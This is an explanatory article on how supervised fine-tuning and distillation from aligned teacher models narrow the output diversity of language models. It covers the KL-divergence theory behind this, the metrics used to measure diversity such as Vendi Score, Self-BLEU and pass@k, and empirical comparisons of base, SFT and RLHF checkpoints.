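# Supervised fine-tuning, teacher distillation and the loss of output diversity in language models

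## What supervised fine-tuning does and what is meant by a narrowed model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a language model on prompts paired with responses so that it learns to answer requests rather than merely continue the text. SFT usually follows pretraining, the long first stage of training on text from the web and other sources, and comes before any stage that rewards the model for good answers. After all these stages, models tend to give less varied answers than they did after pretraining. Someone who asks such a model the same question twenty times may get the same answer each time, worded differently. Some of this loss of variety happens during SFT, and some may arise because other models now write much of the training data.

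The variety has practical uses. Programmers and mathematicians often sample many answers and keep one that passes a check. Extra samples are wasted if they all repeat the same mistake. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, measures how well this method works. Reinforcement learning also needs variety, because a model has to produce better answers before training can reinforce them. On contested questions, a model with one stance gives everyone the same view. The tradeoff is clearest in creative work. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew sixteen stories per prompt from models at different stages of training. The fully trained models' stories beat the pretrained model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, but the sixteen stories amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the pretrained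 model.

### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the model's weights, T for the number of tokens in the response, and y with subscript "<t" for the tokens before position t. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and every stage of training changes this distribution. A program generates a response by drawing from the distribution one token at a time.

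Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in an online textbook on post-training, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

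In many recipes, the next stage is preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which response is better. Developers can train a separate reward model on these comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Or they can skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses prompts whose answers a program can check, such as math problems and coding tasks. The program checks the model's attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

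The order of the training stages and the scale of SFT have changed considerably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the early pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first applied SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labelers, then trained a reward model, then used reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the later changes. By 2024 the open Tülu 3 recipe used around a million SFT examples, most of them written by models. DeepSeek-R1 alternated SFT with reinforcement learning, and its second round of SFT used some 800,000 samples built largely from the model's own filtered answers. The last step for several 2026 models is to train one model to imitate a set of specialist models.

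The most useful case for studying narrowing is a fully open model family. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved states of the model) for a family trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. They also released versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Outsiders can therefore compare the model before and after each stage, and with and without SFT, which they cannot do with the leading commercial models.

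### The loss

SFT has the same objective as pretraining, namely to predict the next token. Take one prompt x and its reference response y*, the response that stands beside it in the training data. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

At each position, the model receives the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reference response, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the next reference token. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to a total loss of about 1.02. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total. Prompt tokens are not included in the sum, so the model learns to write responses, not prompts.

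The formula has no term for other, equally good responses. At each position, the target assigns probability one to the token in the data and zero to every other token.

### Three good answers

In an invented example, the prompt is "Which instrument should a seven-year-old learn first?", and careful writers would answer piano with probability 0.5, ukulele with 0.3 and recorder with 0.2. All three are good answers, and for simplicity each is a single token.

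Entropy puts a number on how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the careful writers, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability, and with three answers it is highest, at 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. For a long response, researchers usually compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and average over positions.

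| | Piano | Ukulele | Recorder | Not an answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful writers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.03 |
| A base model | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| A narrowed model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.38 |

The base model in the table gives the three answers in the right proportions to one another but puts 40 percent of its probability on text that doesn't answer the question. (The table counts that text as one item; counting its many forms separately would make the entropy higher.) Ideal fine-tuning would move that 40 percent to the three answers in proportion to their existing probabilities, which gives exactly the careful writers' distribution. Entropy would drop from 1.29 to 1.03 with no loss of diversity among the answers.

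The narrowed model has gone further. A grader who reads one reply per prompt will find no fault with its usual reply, because the damage shows only over repeated draws. The chance that recorder never appears in ten draws is about 11 percent for the careful writers' distribution and 82 percent for the narrowed model. Narrowing here means a fall in output diversity from one checkpoint to a later one, and it does harm when good answers disappear. A fall in entropy alone doesn't show whether the lost answers were good ones.

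### Why a higher temperature is not a cure

The obvious way to repair a narrowed model is to change how we sample from it. Sampling temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A temperature below one sharpens the distribution, so at T = 0.5 the careful writers' probabilities become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. A temperature above one flattens it. If the vocabulary held only these three words, a temperature of about 4.4 would turn the narrowed model's probabilities into roughly 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, very close to the careful writers' original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

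But vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens. If the narrowed model also gives a one-in-a-million chance to each of a thousand senseless tokens, they hold a tenth of a percent of the probability in total. That share rises to 42 percent at T = 2 and 96 percent at T = 4.4. To avoid such tokens, programs often sample only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95 percent of the probability. At ordinary temperature, piano and ukulele already hold about 98 percent, so this rule excludes recorder.

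Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, reached the same view by analyzing a simplified case. Lowering the temperature can improve quality, but raising it often fails to restore coverage. Temperature is effective for trading quality against coverage only when the model was trained for coverage, so the result depends mostly on training.

### Two ways of being wrong

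Training needs a measure of how far the model's distribution q lies from a target p. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and since it is not symmetric there are two versions:

$$\text{forward: } D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Forward KL averages over the target's answers. It penalizes the model for missing plausible answers, because it grows large when the model almost never gives an answer that the target often gives. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers and grows large when the model often gives an answer that the target almost never would. It therefore penalizes implausible answers, but adds only a small penalty for leaving out a good one.

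The instrument example shows how big the difference is. Suppose the target also gives a bad answer, "drill", a probability of one in a thousand, with the other three answers reduced slightly to make room. One model cuts "recorder" to one in a thousand and divides the lost probability between "piano" and "ukulele". A second model keeps the three good answers in proportion but gives "drill" a probability of one in five.

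| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never says "recorder" | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Says "drill" a fifth of the time | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In theory, SFT should preserve the variety in its training data, because it minimizes the forward KL from the data to the model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that the average cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the data plus this KL. Training can't change the entropy of the data, so minimizing the loss minimizes the KL. If a training set held many answers to the instrument question in the careful writers' proportions, the lowest possible average loss would be 1.03, and only a model with those same proportions would reach it. The narrowed model would have a loss of 1.59.

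In practice, entropy falls anyway. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, found that SFT lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models, predecessors of Olmo 3, on both the fine-tuning data and pretraining text. They also proved that a model trained to convergence with forward KL has at least as much entropy as its target, on average over its training data. But fine-tuning data has low entropy, so a model can satisfy this bound and still lose much of the entropy it started with.

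Reinforcement learning is closer to reverse KL, at least where developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best achievable distribution is then the starting one with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model has the careful writers' proportions, piano earns one point more than the others, and β is 0.5, the result is 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. This target is itself narrow, whichever KL is used to approach it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes this argument in general form, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the slogan that forward KL covers and reverse KL collapses. Many recent recipes drop the penalty, and the equivalence with reverse KL then no longer holds exactly.

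### Teachers, students and the question

SFT trains a model to match the distribution its reference responses came from. In 2022, people wrote those responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that model-written responses have since largely replaced human-written ones in instruction data, because strong models write better completions than most people can at scale.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which supplies the responses. Strictly, the term means that the student learns from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, but it is also commonly used when the student goes through ordinary SFT on answers the teacher has written. Most teachers are aligned teachers, meaning they have been trained to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences, so they may already be narrow. If the teacher answers the instrument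 question with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a student that copies it perfectly will be exactly as narrow, even if there was no flaw in the student's own training.

A student can also end up narrower than its data. In both cases, the practical question is what makes a base model lose good answers when it is tuned on a given set of prompt-response pairs, and which choices prevent this. Researchers disagree about which cause to examine first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, blame the cross-entropy loss, which takes no account of alternatives to the reference response. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets what the base model knew. Karouzos and colleagues found that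 the stage at which Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity varied with the make-up of the training data, even when the sequence of methods was the same. A developer can keep the dataset and change the objective if the loss function is the main cause. But if the responses were already narrow, a new objective will at best reproduce a narrow teacher more faithfully, and the money is better spent on other responses.

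## Measuring whether a fine-tuned checkpoint has narrowed

A developer needs to know whether a checkpoint has narrowed, and on what kinds of prompt, before choosing between changing the loss and changing the training responses. Narrowing shows only over repeated samples, so the test has to draw many answers per prompt from the model before and after fine-tuning and compare how varied the two sets are.

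### The test procedure

1. Choose prompts like those the model will meet in use, and leave out any that occur in the fine-tuning data. Include some with many good answers, such as stories and advice, and some whose answers a program can check.
2. Draw K answers per prompt from the base model and K from the tuned checkpoint, with the same temperature, cutoff rule and length limit.
3. Score each set of K answers with at least one measure of wording and one of content.
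4. Remove the answers that fail a quality check, and score the rest again.
5. Take the difference between the two checkpoints on each prompt, then average the differences.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Karouzos and colleagues used the same numbers of prompts and answers for most tasks but sampled at temperature 0.6. They also deleted the models' written-out reasoning before scoring, so that only the final answers counted.

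Sixteen draws per prompt are enough for an average over hundreds of prompts, but too few to judge a single prompt. An answer with a probability of 5 percent has a 44 percent chance of never appearing in sixteen draws, and it takes 59 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Comparing two separate sets of draws from the base model also helps, because any difference between them is noise. A drop after fine-tuning should be clearly larger than that difference.

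### Within one prompt and across prompts

A model can lose variety within each prompt or across all of them. Let D be any diversity score for a set of texts, N the number of prompts, and O with subscript i the set of K answers to prompt i. Kirk and colleagues define

$$D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i) \qquad\qquad D_{\text{across}} = D\big(\{o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_N\}\big)$$

where each lowercase o is the first answer to its prompt. A model that gives one fixed answer to every question scores zero within prompts, yet it can score high across them because the questions differ. Low diversity across prompts points to a house style, with the same tone and layout whatever the user asked. The second score also depends on how varied the prompts are, so it means something only when both checkpoints answer the same ones. The rest of this section is about diversity within a prompt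 unless it says otherwise.

### Measures of wording

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Long texts reuse common words, so the score falls as answers get longer, and fine-tuning often changes their length. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD):

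$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

U is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in C random draws if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. On outputs from ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with human diversity ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

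The correction is weak for small samples. Sixteen answers of 200 tokens make 3,200 tokens, and with the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, the formula divides by about 3,040 instead of 3,200. Real text repeats words much sooner than random draws do, so a checkpoint that writes longer answers can still get a lower score. Reports of EAD should therefore include answer lengths.

Self-BLEU, introduced in *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), measures overlap between answers. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer using all the others as references, then averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. Larger sets tend to score higher because each answer has more references to match. The usual remedy, described in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming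 via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), is to score random subsets of equal size. Self-BLEU has a mixed record at detecting lost diversity, and the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work in which it was weak at detecting collapse.

All these scores count a paraphrase as variety. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowd workers write sets of replies to the same message, asking for varied wording in every set but varied content in only half. In one example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in one set range from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really", while those in the other all amount to "not much". Scores based on n-grams distinguished the two kinds of set poorly, neural similarity models did better, and human raters did best by a wide margin. The n-gram scores did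 follow sampling temperature closely, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form, not its content.

Fine-tuning can increase the diversity of a model's wording while reducing the diversity of its content. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD, which measures wording, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a fully trained one, while a measure of content diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only EAD would have concluded that training more than tripled the model's diversity.

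### Measures of content

That content measure was sentence-embedding distance. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the answers are identical and near 1 when they are unrelated.

The Vendi Score turns the same similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the exponential of entropy gives an effective number of species. The tester fills a K-by-K table with the similarity of every pair of answers, divides it by K and computes its eigenvalues, which are never negative and add up to one. Then

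$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

If answers are identical within each group and unrelated across groups, each nonzero eigenvalue equals one group's share of the sample. Sixteen identical answers give a single eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1. Two unrelated groups of equal size give two eigenvalues of one half and a score of 2. For the instrument question, if the three instruments count as unrelated, a large sample from the careful writers would score about 2.8 and one from the narrowed model about 1.5.

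The count has an advantage over the average distance, which levels off as variety grows:

| Equal, unrelated groups among 16 answers | Average distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

A model that went from sixteen distinct answers to eight would lose half its Vendi Score but only 7 percent of its average distance.

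The standard Vendi Score gives rare answers little weight, which is a drawback when the concern is that they are disappearing. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, the order q, that changes this weight. Suppose fourteen of sixteen answers are piano, one is ukulele and one is recorder. The standard score (q = 1) is 1.6. At q = 0.1 it is 2.8, and losing either rare answer would lower the score much more. At infinite q it is 1.1 and depends only on piano's share of the answers. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity.

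Both measures depend on the quality of the embedding. Two stories with opposite endings may get similar vectors because they share characters and a setting, and many embedding models cut off inputs after a few hundred tokens. Because both scores are computed from the same similarities, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average over both directions. The score is one minus the mean over all pairs. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 means they are logically independent, and anything above 1 means they contradict one another on balance. This can detect a difference in stance that an embedding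 obscures. But the classifiers were trained on single sentences, so longer answers have to be compared sentence by sentence, and the researchers pair the sentences by position. Contradictions can also come from mistakes. When the researchers stopped the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from reasoning before it answered grade-school math problems, its diversity score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, which they attribute to more varied wrong answers.

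Measuring next-token entropy requires access to the model's token probabilities but no second model. However, it treats every choice of token alike. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer in which the first token picks the instrument in the careful writers' proportions and everything after it is fixed. The average entropy is 1.03 divided by 100, or about 0.01 nats. Another model always recommends piano, but its 100-token answer has ten places where it chooses between two equally likely synonyms. Its average entropy is 0.07 nats, nearly seven times as high, even though its recommendation never varies. Entropy is useful for following one model through training and for finding the positions where choices disappear, but it shouldn't be the only measure of narrowing.

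### Pass@k

For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k measures whether variety helps to find a solution. If a sampled answer to problem x is correct with probability ρ, all k samples fail with probability (1 − ρ) to the power k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore write

$$\text{pass@}k(x) = 1 - (1 - \rho_x)^k$$

and average over the problems. Two checkpoints with the same average accuracy can come out far apart:

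| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

B is nearly certain to solve problem 1 on its first attempt, so the other nine attempts add almost nothing. On problem 2, it has only a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Narrowing produces this pattern because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer per problem has a success rate close to one where that answer is right and close to zero where it is wrong.

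Dang and colleagues make the connection precise with an upper bound on average pass@k:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{pass@}k\right] \le 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho_x]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho_x)\Big)^{k/2}$$

At a fixed average error rate, more variance between problems lowers the upper bound. The bound can be loose, as it is for checkpoint B, where it is 0.98 and the true value is 0.70.

With few samples, putting the observed success rate into the formula tends to give too low a result. If c of n samples are correct, the unbiased estimate is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain at least one correct answer:

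$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in sixteen samples, the unbiased estimator gives a pass@10 of 0.63, while the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the fraction of successful samples, gives 0.48. Dang and colleagues used the simple formula but drew 100 samples per problem, which makes the error smaller.

Pass@k doesn't register variety among correct answers. A model that solves every problem by the same method has a perfect score.

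### Removing the bad answers

A base model makes many different mistakes, which raise its diversity score. If fine-tuning removes them, the score falls even if the model keeps all its good answers. To measure quality-filtered diversity, Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance once over all K answers and once over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. The gap between the two scores is the spread that comes from errors. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, their base model scored 0.411 over all its programs but only 0.123 over those that passed the tests, so a tuned model could lose 70 percent of the first score without losing any working solutions.

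The filter can also bias the comparison. A weak base model gets two or more correct answers mostly on easy problems, so its filtered score may cover a different set of problems from the tuned model's. A fair comparison uses only prompts on which both models have enough correct answers, and it scores the same number of answers from each, since the Vendi Score can't exceed the number of answers scored.

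For open-ended tasks, a quality threshold replaces the correctness check, and the tester has to decide what to count among the outputs that pass. Suppose a base model writes four usable stories in sixteen draws, all different, while a tuned model writes sixteen usable stories of six kinds. The base model's usable stories are more varied, but the tuned model produces more distinct ones from the same number of draws. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports a similar result. Preference-tuned models varied less in words and syntax than SFT or base models but scored higher on "effective semantic diversity" because more of their outputs were good. That measure suits someone who wants a pool of usable drafts. A tester who wants to know whether training removed good answers has to compare the variety among the good outputs.

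### Temperature and the base model's prompt

Sampling settings can create an apparent narrowing or exaggerate a real one. In the instrument example, the base model's distribution is equivalent to 2.8 distinct answers at temperature 1 and 2.3 at temperature 0.5, while the tuned model's is equivalent to 1.5 and 1.05. A tester who ran the base model at 1 and the tuned model at 0.5, perhaps because those were the recommended settings, would compare 2.8 with 1.05. Temperature 1 with no cutoff shows the distribution that training produced, and the deployment settings show what users will get, so it makes sense to report both. Karouzos and colleagues found that moving the base model from its recommended settings to their shared ones reduced its embedding diversity by 11 percent, which was small compared with the losses they found after training.

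The base model's prompt is harder to get right. A base model given a bare question may write something other than an answer, and that text counts as diversity unless it is filtered out. A "Question" and "Answer" layout or a few worked examples will produce more usable text, but the examples may also make the answers resemble them. Because no single prompt is neutral, it is safer to try several and check whether the result holds under all of them.

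### Chat templates

Developers usually fine-tune chat models on text in a fixed template, with special markers that open the user's turn and the model's turn. The template alone can change how varied a model's answers are. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions in each model's full chat template and as plain text. Across nine tasks, plain text gave more diverse answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. Its embedding distance on a short-story task was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. The template also lowered next-token entropy and weakened the effect of raising the temperature.

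The special markers are only part of the cause. Diversity stayed below the plain-text level when the researchers replaced the markers with meaningless ones, and also when they kept only the words "user" and "assistant".

In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template, then tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 39 to 24 percent, and the score on a test of following formatting instructions fell from 31 to 16 percent. The programming score rose from 16 to 30 percent. The two declines suggest that some of the extra variety may come from answers that ignore the task, since the diversity scores had no quality filter.

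The more promising variant used plain text in both training and testing. It reached 44 percent on the math problems, and its embedding distance on one story task was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the model that used the template throughout. But it scored lower on programming, and its book recommendations were less varied. The result comes from one small model, so it justifies testing the training format but not yet abandoning templates.

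If the base model gets plain text and the tuned checkpoint gets its template, the difference between their outputs reflects both the new weights and the new prompt. Running the tuned checkpoint with and without the template separates these effects. The plain-text run shows the effect of the new weights under a shared prompt, and the templated run shows what users will see.

### Patterns that general metrics miss

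A checkpoint can pass all these tests and still write stories that all open the same way and follow the same emotional arc. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, measured both features and found that diversity in both collapsed, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. Researchers had judged those methods by word-based and embedding-based scores, which can stay high even when every story shares the same kind of opening and arc.

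A diversity measure should count features that matter for the task. Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o assign a topic to each generated news item, then computed the entropy of the topics. The same method works for types of opening. For math, Dang and colleagues counted distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, which shows whether a model has more than one way to reach an answer. Human readers remain the best check on content, but in pilots by Tevet and Berant, they struggled with sets of more than ten answers and rated poorly written sets as less diverse. The final instructions asked raters to judge the quality of one answer first, then ignore quality when rating the diversity of the set.

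## What supervised-only checkpoints show beside base and reward-trained models

Checkpoints trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) help test whether reward training is the only cause of lost output diversity. Reward was long the main suspected cause, because a model trained for a high score gains nothing from its second-best answer and so should drift toward the highest-scoring one. SFT has no reward to optimize, so if an SFT-only checkpoint is already less diverse than its base model, reward can't be the only cause. Researchers have measured many such checkpoints, and their estimates of SFT's share of the loss range from very little to nearly all of it.

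### The text-davinci-002 episode

In 2022, people experimenting with text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, noticed that it put unusually high probability on particular answers. When they asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. When they asked whether bugs are real, it replied that there was no one answer. Raising the temperature made little difference. They called the pattern mode collapse, a mode being a peak in a probability distribution. They blamed RLHF because almost everyone assumed that OpenAI had trained the model with the RLHF method in its InstructGPT paper.

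OpenAI's model index later showed that text-davinci-002 had received only supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations by human writers and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. A model could therefore lose much of its output diversity without any reinforcement learning.

Reward could still have contributed to the narrowness. Keeping only top-rated samples applies a preference, since an acceptable answer that labelers rate 6 never reaches the training set. According to Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some of them had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied their narrowness. Outsiders never saw the data, so they could not tell whether SFT had caused the narrowness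 or passed it on from the earlier models.

A small test in 2023 suggested that RLHF might narrow a model less than SFT does. The testers compared text-davinci-002, trained with SFT, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, with their base model, code-davinci-002. On the original random-integer prompt, the RLHF model did not collapse to 97. On a reworded request, the base model had the lowest entropy, although text-davinci-002 mostly failed to answer with a number. Two more prompts, which imitated a Python session and a command line, produced no consistent entropy ranking. The testers also argued that RLHF might narrow a model less because it usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which ordinary SFT lacks.

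The objections were good. Four or five prompts about random numbers are weak evidence for a general claim, and OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so the entropies were uncertain. More importantly, the entropy of one token may not reflect the loss of diversity that readers notice. OpenAI researchers had once overtrained a model to produce positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party however they began. Users who asked for poetry similarly reported that text-davinci-003 kept producing bland, cheerful verse, while text-davinci-002 would switch topics and forms. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published soon afterward, also showed a model becoming overconfident after RLHF.

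The theoretical argument also has a gap. In the standard recipe, the penalty measures drift from the SFT model because reinforcement learning starts there, so it can't protect anything that SFT has already removed.

### SFT against RLHF

Kirk and colleagues avoided this guesswork about commercial models by using models whose training they knew. For summarization, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries and used it to train the SFT checkpoint further with reinforcement learning. For a given post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and embedding distance, but entailment-based diversity hardly differed. The trends were the same across several sizes of OPT, an older model family.

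They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which draws sixteen summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across different posts, these selected summaries were at least about as varied as ordinary SFT samples in wording and embeddings, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. Selecting for high reward therefore can't by itself explain why RLHF summaries of different posts are more alike, and something in the optimization must also contribute.

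Another of their experiments counts against the argument from the drift penalty. Strengthening the penalty lowered both the RLHF model's performance and its diversity within each prompt. If the penalty preserved variety, diversity should have moved back toward the SFT model's level.

For instruction following, however, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF, using models released by the AlpacaFarm project. They suspect this is because their measures suit short outputs and the RLHF model tends to write longer answers. Another possible reason is that people wrote the reference summaries, while text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, wrote the responses for instruction following. An SFT model that imitates an RLHF model may have little variety left for its own RLHF stage to remove. Since the task, the length of the answers and the writer of the responses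 all changed together, we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

The study also can't show that SFT is harmless, because its diversity comparison has no base model. Suppose the SFT model scores 50 and the RLHF model 25. If the base model scored 55, RLHF caused most of the loss, but if it scored 100, SFT caused twice as much loss as RLHF. The study is often cited as evidence that RLHF causes narrowing, and it is good evidence that RLHF adds to it. Estimating how much SFT contributes requires other evidence.

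### Base models before and after SFT

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and compared each with its version before fine-tuning. The table gives Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means less varied output.

| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after SFT | Short prompts, before | Short prompts, after SFT |
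|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |

Overlap roughly doubled on stories for five of the six models and more than tripled on short prompts for four. This training used no reward model or preference data. Quality also rose, with a language model judge's average rating of Mistral's stories going from 3.9 to 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 5.

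The exception is Qwen-3-8B on stories, where overlap fell slightly. Its developers had already trained it to reason before answering, and it still tried to do so without a chat template. It also started with about twice the overlap of the other models, so it had less variety to lose. Klypa and Cherednichenko reasonably conclude that SFT studies should start with models that have only been pretrained. The Mistral, OLMo and Pythia models they tested meet that condition, and all three became less varied on both kinds of prompt.

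It is harder to say how much of this was a loss of good answers, because Self-BLEU measures only wording and these scores include weak answers as well as good ones. The training also used QLoRA, which keeps a compressed copy of the model fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and might reduce diversity more or less than QLoRA does.

The teacher is a bigger complication, because Alpaca's responses came from text-davinci-003, the same RLHF model that wrote AlpacaFarm's. The experiment therefore shows the effect of learning from one aligned teacher, and the student may have inherited some of its narrowing from that teacher. It probably didn't inherit all of it, since changing only the loss, with the same responses, left the models more varied. This evidence isn't decisive, though, because a loss that fits the teacher less closely would preserve variety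 whether the teacher or cross-entropy caused the narrowing. Measuring the teacher's diversity would require sampling many answers from it for each prompt and scoring them the same way as the student's.

### Fiction, stage by stage

Studies of creative writing have mostly attributed the loss of diversity to preference training. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attribute the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. That work dealt mainly with the smaller Pythia models, as Klypa and Cherednichenko point out, so its result may not carry over to larger ones.

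In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 53 story prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with at least 50 stories by people, and generated 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1. Among stories written for the same prompt, the tuned versions' output was less diverse than the base versions' on every measure. This was true whether the tuned models received the prompt in the chat template or in the same plain text as the base models. The template alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, though it usually widened it.

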